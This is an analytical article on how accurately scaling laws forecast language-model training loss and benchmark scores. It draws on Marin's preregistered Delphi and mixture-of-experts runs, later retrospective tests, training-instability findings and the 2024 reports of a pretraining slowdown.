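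The largest Delphi run trained a 25-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens, with a budget of 10^23 operations. A forecast based on runs with about 1/300 of that compute came within 0.2% of its final loss. On the refitted Chinchilla formula, 0.2% of the loss at this budget is about 2% of the excess loss, equivalent to an 11% change in compute. The conversion is rough because Delphi's text and tokenizer differ from Chinchilla's, but it suggests the error is small enough for almost any decision about training.

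A later test makes the result look somewhat less precise. *Meta Models* (2026) compared how well several methods, fitted to the 81 runs between 3 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^20 operations, predicted the final loss of the seven largest Delphi runs. Three of the seven used 10^21 operations, three used 10^22 and one used 10^23. The loss was measured on Paloma, a benchmark of text from many sources.

| Method | Average error on the seven runs (nats) |
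|---|---|
| Five-constant formula plus a neural network that predicts its errors | 0.009 |
| The Delphi team's earlier forecast | 0.018 |
| Decision trees | 0.128 |
| Five-constant formula alone | 0.149 |

For a loss between 2 and 3 nats, 0.2% is at most 0.006 nats. If the team's registered forecast and the one in this table refer to the same loss, the errors on the six smaller runs must have averaged about 0.02 nats, even though those runs were closer to the fit window. In that case, the close match at 10^23 was partly luck. If errors are normally distributed and average 0.02 nats in size, a forecast will land within 0.005 nats about one time in six. An expected error of around 1% is a safer reading of Delphi than 0.2%.

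The most accurate method in the table had errors of 0.005 nats at 10^21 operations, 0.006 at 10^22 and 0.032 at 10^23. There was only one run at 10^23, so we can't tell whether the fivefold increase in the last step was due to chance or to the learned correction starting to fail.

The five-constant formula's forecast was about eight times worse than the Delphi team's on the same runs, probably because the formula has to cover every combination of N and D, including extreme ones. For example, the Delphi grid contains a model with 6.7 billion parameters trained on only 7 billion tokens, about one token per parameter. The team only needed to predict models whose proportions were already set by its recipe.

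Videau and colleagues found the same advantage in another collection of runs. Near the best ratio of tokens to parameters, a simple power law fitted separately to each ratio had an error of 0.77% on the runs that used the most compute. Their own formula had a slightly larger error, and the additive formula a much larger one. Fitting one ratio at a time makes forecasting easier, but the resulting law can't be used to compare ratios, which was the purpose of the 2020 rule.

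### Marin's larger runs

Marin then switched to a mixture-of-experts architecture. Each token passes through only some of the parameters in such a model, so compute per token depends on the number of active parameters rather than the total. Marin's first large model of this kind had 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active, and trained on a trillion tokens. Its preregistered loss was 2.252 (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*).

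Hall (2026) reports in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that the run finished within 1% of the forecast. According to the summary published with Liang's post, the result was better than the forecast. If both are right, the final loss was between about 2.23 and 2.25.

On the refitted formula, a 1% error corresponds to a factor of about 1.75 in compute at this budget. A forecast this accurate can confirm that a run is healthy, but it might not reveal a mistake that wasted 40% of the compute.

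Marin needed a new fit because the new model used a more efficient recipe. Hall reports that it was 6.7 times as efficient in theory as the dense Delphi recipe, in which every token uses all the parameters. By the refitted formula, that lowers the loss by about 0.06 nats. The Delphi law would therefore have overestimated the new run's loss by about 3%, despite its accuracy on the old recipe. The practical speedup on Marin's hardware was only 3.6 times, because hardware does not run every operation equally efficiently. A scaling law based on operation counts does not account for that difference.

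Marin's next model, Snowball, had 67 billion parameters, of which 2 billion were active, and trained on 10 trillion tokens. That is about 5,000 tokens per active parameter, compared with 24 for the largest Delphi run. Dial (2026) reports in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* that both mixture-of-experts runs came within 1% of their loss targets, with no sudden jumps in loss. Snowball is useful evidence because few published tests reach such a high ratio of tokens to active parameters. Its loss can't be compared directly with the earlier model's because Snowball's training text contained more code, which is easier to predict.

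The most ambitious test so far is a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, trained on 18 trillion tokens. Training took about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, counting only active parameters. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) cites a public forecast of the model's Paloma score, based on runs with 1/300 of the compute. About two weeks after the launch, Hall wrote that training was following the predictions and was "almost boringly well" behaved. The run ended on 5 November 2026.

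However, this test is less informative than Delphi because Open Athena's team planned to improve the model during training, which is why it called its forecast a lower bound on performance. Dial lists several changes, including two to the data mixture and two increases in context length, from about 4,000 tokens to 16,000 and then 65,000. If the scaling law underestimated the loss by 0.03 nats and the changes reduced the loss by the same amount, the forecast would look perfect. A loss below the forecast would be equally hard to interpret.

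The team could separate the two effects by applying the same changes to some of the small runs and fitting the law again. It could also test the original forecast on only the part of the run before the first change. Keeping the recipe fixed would give a cleaner test than either method, but a team with one chance to train its best model has good reasons to make improvements during the run.

### Problems that a loss forecast does not include

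A scaling law predicts the final loss of a run that goes well, but not how likely the run is to go well. Marin's history shows that a run going badly can be a larger risk than an inaccurate loss prediction.

Before Delphi, Marin trained a dense model with 32 billion parameters. Hall admits that the team chose its hyperparameters without much testing and launched on computers that could be taken away at short notice. When the loss began to spike, the team had to change the architecture mid-run, notably by normalizing the attention queries and keys, and finally moved to more stable hardware. The model turned out well, but no curve fitted to the small models' final losses would have predicted the spikes or the changes made in response.

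The team looked for such problems before the 535-billion-parameter run. Dial considered "unknown unknowns" the largest risk, so the team used the new hardware as much as possible in the month before launch and inspected many plots by hand. This uncovered several faults.

One problem was a numerical error in the output layer. In about one run out of ten, the size of the layer's parameters collapsed roughly once every 10,000 steps. A small test run of 5,000 steps would have a 10% chance of being affected and, if affected, about a 39% chance of showing the fault, so a single test would reveal it only 4% of the time. The planned run had about 390,000 steps, so if it was affected, the fault would occur around 39 times. Small runs can therefore miss a problem because they are short, even if the problem is unrelated to model size.

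The team found another fault by making training slightly harder. It had extended Delphi's rule of holding weight matrices at a fixed size to the embedding parameters. At the intended learning rate this looked fine. Dial then compared three learning rates for the embedding in a model trained with 9 × 10^18 operations:

| Learning rate relative to the plan | Largest gradient spike relative to the median |
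|---|---|
| 1.0 | About 6 times |
| 1.2 | About 60 times |
| 1.4 | About 700 times |

The optimizer uses the gradient to decide how to change each parameter, and a large spike in the gradient can damage the model. The planned setting was close to unstable, although nothing seemed wrong with it. Excluding the embedding from the fixed-size rule solved the problem. Together, the three runs used about 1/90,000 of the main run's compute, and they could reveal a problem that neither the final loss nor a normal loss curve would have shown.

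A third fault appeared only in models trained on very many tokens for their size. When the team dropped a small penalty on extreme output scores, the loss diverged in these long runs. A series of compute-optimal runs would not have shown this. The main run used almost 800 tokens per active parameter, far more than a compute-optimal run would, so the team kept the penalty.

These findings also made the team more cautious about changing anything else. Marin's two earlier mixture-of-experts runs had been stable, and Dial argues that a very different architecture would have to offer a larger advantage because the team could no longer rely on that evidence.

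### Forecasts of task scores

Extrapolations of task scores have a less consistent record. In a 2025 meta-analysis of published results, Lourie, Hu and Cho found a close linear relationship between training loss and task score in 39% of cases, allowing for simple transformations of either. They also found that apparently harmless changes to an experiment, such as measuring the loss on a different text, could completely change the trend or even reverse it.

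This result describes the shape of trends, not the probability that a given forecast will succeed. A task whose score follows a smooth S-curve could fail the test for linearity and still be predictable with the right formula, and a trend that is straight across small models can bend at larger scale. The sensitivity to the setup is harder to dismiss, because even a good fit may depend on a choice the experimenter considered irrelevant.

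Some trends reverse with more scale. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse, produced eleven such tasks. Google researchers later tested models trained with up to five times as much compute as those in the contest. Only four of the eleven tasks still showed a steady decline, while on six the scores fell and then recovered. For those six, extrapolating the contest results to five times the compute would have predicted the wrong direction of change.

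Average performance over many tasks is easier to predict than performance on a single task. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* tested forecasts of BIG-Bench and MMLU performance from compute. Overall performance followed a fairly smooth S-curve and was moderately predictable. Individual tasks were less predictable, though the forecasts still did better than chance or a simple average for each task. We would expect this if much of the error is specific to each task. If 100 tasks have independent errors of 10 percentage points, the error of their average is 1 point. Averaging doesn't reduce an error that affects all the tasks in the same direction, and it doesn't help someone who needs to forecast one particular skill.

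The Delphi team forecast individual benchmarks in two steps. According to Marin Community, the first curve converts compute into a continuous measure, such as the log probability of the correct option or the bits per byte of a correct solution. The second, an S-curve fitted to models outside the Delphi family, converts this measure into accuracy. The intermediate measure is necessary because below about 10^21 operations the models' accuracy stays near chance while the probabilities improve smoothly. The team applied the method to MMLU, GSM8K and the programming benchmark HumanEval.

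*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) tested this procedure as a baseline for its own method, which forecasts from versions of a benchmark with hints added. It used stronger models from other developers to fit the S-curve, and that curve fitted well. But the forecasts became poor once enough of the large Delphi models were left out of the fit. The main cause was error in the first curve, from compute to bits per byte, rather than in the conversion from loss to accuracy, which is usually the suspected weak point.

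A small error in the predicted loss can matter because the S-curve that converts loss to accuracy is steep in the middle. If a reduction of 0.1 bits per byte there raises accuracy by 40 percentage points, an error of 0.02 bits per byte becomes an error of 8 points. Near the top or bottom of the curve, the same error would hardly change the accuracy forecast.

Fitting the S-curve also requires reference models that already score higher than the planned model. This suits an open project catching up with larger laboratories, but a laboratory training the world's strongest model has no stronger models to use and would have to extrapolate the second curve as well as the first. *Hinted Scaling Laws* also found that bits per byte scaled much less cleanly in families of models given additional training after pretraining, so the method may not carry over to the products people use.

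Forecasters can avoid the middle step by fitting accuracy directly against compute, which removes one source of error but requires small models that already score above chance. For problems where a model can make several attempts, *Pretraining Scaling Laws* (2025) forecasts pass-at-k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. It bases the forecast on training compute, on parameters and tokens, or on the probability the model gives to a reference solution. It found that changing k changes how accurately the laws extrapolate to models trained with more compute.

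A short calculation suggests why. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then pass-at-k is 1 − (1 − p)^k:

| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 63% | Nearly 100% |

On an ordinary test with one attempt, all three of these models would look almost equally incapable. With 100 attempts the differences are obvious, and with 1,000 the best model is at the ceiling. The number of attempts, k, therefore determines which models provide useful information for the fit. Choosing k also gives the forecaster an extra way to get a good result by chance, unless k is fixed before the larger model is tested.

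Hu and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to the average loss, which can hide changes in the losses on individual tokens. They therefore trained a neural network on the histories of earlier models and gave it the individual losses as input. The network treats a model's progress as a time series and doesn't assume that every task follows the same kind of curve.

### Reports that pretraining had slowed

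In November 2024, several news organizations reported that leading laboratories were getting smaller gains than they had hoped from larger pretraining runs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded that there was no wall. The reports relied largely on unnamed sources and gave no fitted law, compute budget or measured loss, so they don't show whether any scaling law had failed.

Gains can disappoint even when a scaling law holds, because a power law with a floor predicts that they will shrink. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, increasing compute from 10^23 to 10^24 operations lowers the loss by 0.072 nats, and the next two tenfold increases lower it by 0.048 and 0.032. A laboratory could find the last improvement too small to justify its cost even if the loss matched the forecast exactly. It could also get the loss it expected and be disappointed by the task scores.

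Later progress in commercial models doesn't show whether extrapolated scaling laws have held. Developers have also changed their data and architectures and added large amounts of reinforcement learning, so larger pretraining runs may explain little of the improvement. Testing an extrapolated law requires the pretraining loss and the loss forecast for that run, which the largest laboratories rarely publish.

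Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports the losses of four models, trained with roughly 10^21 to 10^24 operations, on three kinds of text left out of training. The table shows how much the loss fell from each model to the next, in bits per byte.

| Text | 10^21 to 10^22 | 10^22 to 10^23 | 10^23 to 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 0.024 | 0.020 | 0.008 |
| Research papers | 0.064 | 0.056 | 0.024 |
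| Mathematical reasoning | 0.120 | 0.123 | 0.060 |

If a power law with a floor holds and the steps are equal, each gain should be the same fraction of the one before. For code, the second gain was 83% of the first, but the third was 40% of the second. The ratio fell similarly for the other two kinds of text. A curve of this form drawn through the first three models' losses would have predicted losses of 0.185 for code and 0.358 for research papers at the fourth. The actual values, 0.194 and 0.383, were 5% and 7% higher.

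The compute budgets in the table are rounded, but uneven steps between them can't easily explain the change. Magic says it matched DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, using about 1.6 × 10^23 operations, roughly half of what GPT-3 used, and then scaled up tenfold. Its third model has nearly the same losses as DeepSeek's on code and research papers. If that is the model that matched DeepSeek's, the first two steps together span at most 2.2 orders of magnitude of compute, and the loss on code fell at least twice as fast over them as in the last step.

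This may be a real slowdown, but four models are too few to identify its cause. The largest run could have been tuned less well or had less fresh text relative to its size. The fourth model was still the best on all three kinds of text, and Magic reports that it beat every public open-weight base model on such measures, so the slowdown is not evidence that scaling has stopped improving models.

The same figures show that a scaling law from one laboratory is a poor guide to another's models. Magic estimates that its recipe needs 48 times less compute than DeepSeek V4 Pro's to reach the same loss on private code, and 127 times less on mathematical reasoning. Compared with NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, it needs 47 times less on code but only 15 times less on mathematics. These are the company's own estimates on text it chose, but differences this large would make any forecast of a competitor's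 model from compute alone unreliable.

### Which forecasts become public

Published scaling-law forecasts have probably succeeded more often than forecasts overall, because teams have more reason to publish a success than a failure. If half of all forecasts failed, and teams published 80% of the successes and 20% of the failures, then 80% of the published forecasts would be successes. We don't know the actual proportions, and a company may also withhold a success to protect its methods.

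In retrospective tests, *Meta Models*, Videau and colleagues, and Bryant and Liu all held out the larger runs from their fits, and all found their own method the most accurate overall. Holding runs out prevents a formula from fitting them directly, but researchers can still try many formulas, settings and cutoffs and report the combination that best predicted the held-out runs.

Registering a forecast before the run removes most of this freedom, which makes Marin's results more persuasive than their small number might suggest. The largest Delphi run, the 129-billion-parameter model and Snowball all came within 1% of their targets. But even three successes in three independent attempts would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true failure rate as high as 63%. These attempts weren't fully independent, because the same team made them and carried what it had learned from each run to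 the next.

These results also cover a limited range. All three compute budgets were close to 10^23 operations, well below those of the largest commercial models, and the 535-billion-parameter run extended the range by a factor of about 20 only with changes to the recipe during the extension. A team with a different optimizer or less thorough tuning can't assume its predictions will match Marin's 1% error. It would have to fit its own series of small models and test the prediction on its largest run, held out from the fit.

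Registered forecasts would be more informative if they included an interval, because a single number such as 2.252 doesn't specify how large a miss would count as a failure. If a team registered an 80% interval before every large run and published every result, outsiders could count how often the loss fell inside it. About ten such runs would be enough to reveal intervals that are far too narrow, even if the first few losses fell inside them by luck.
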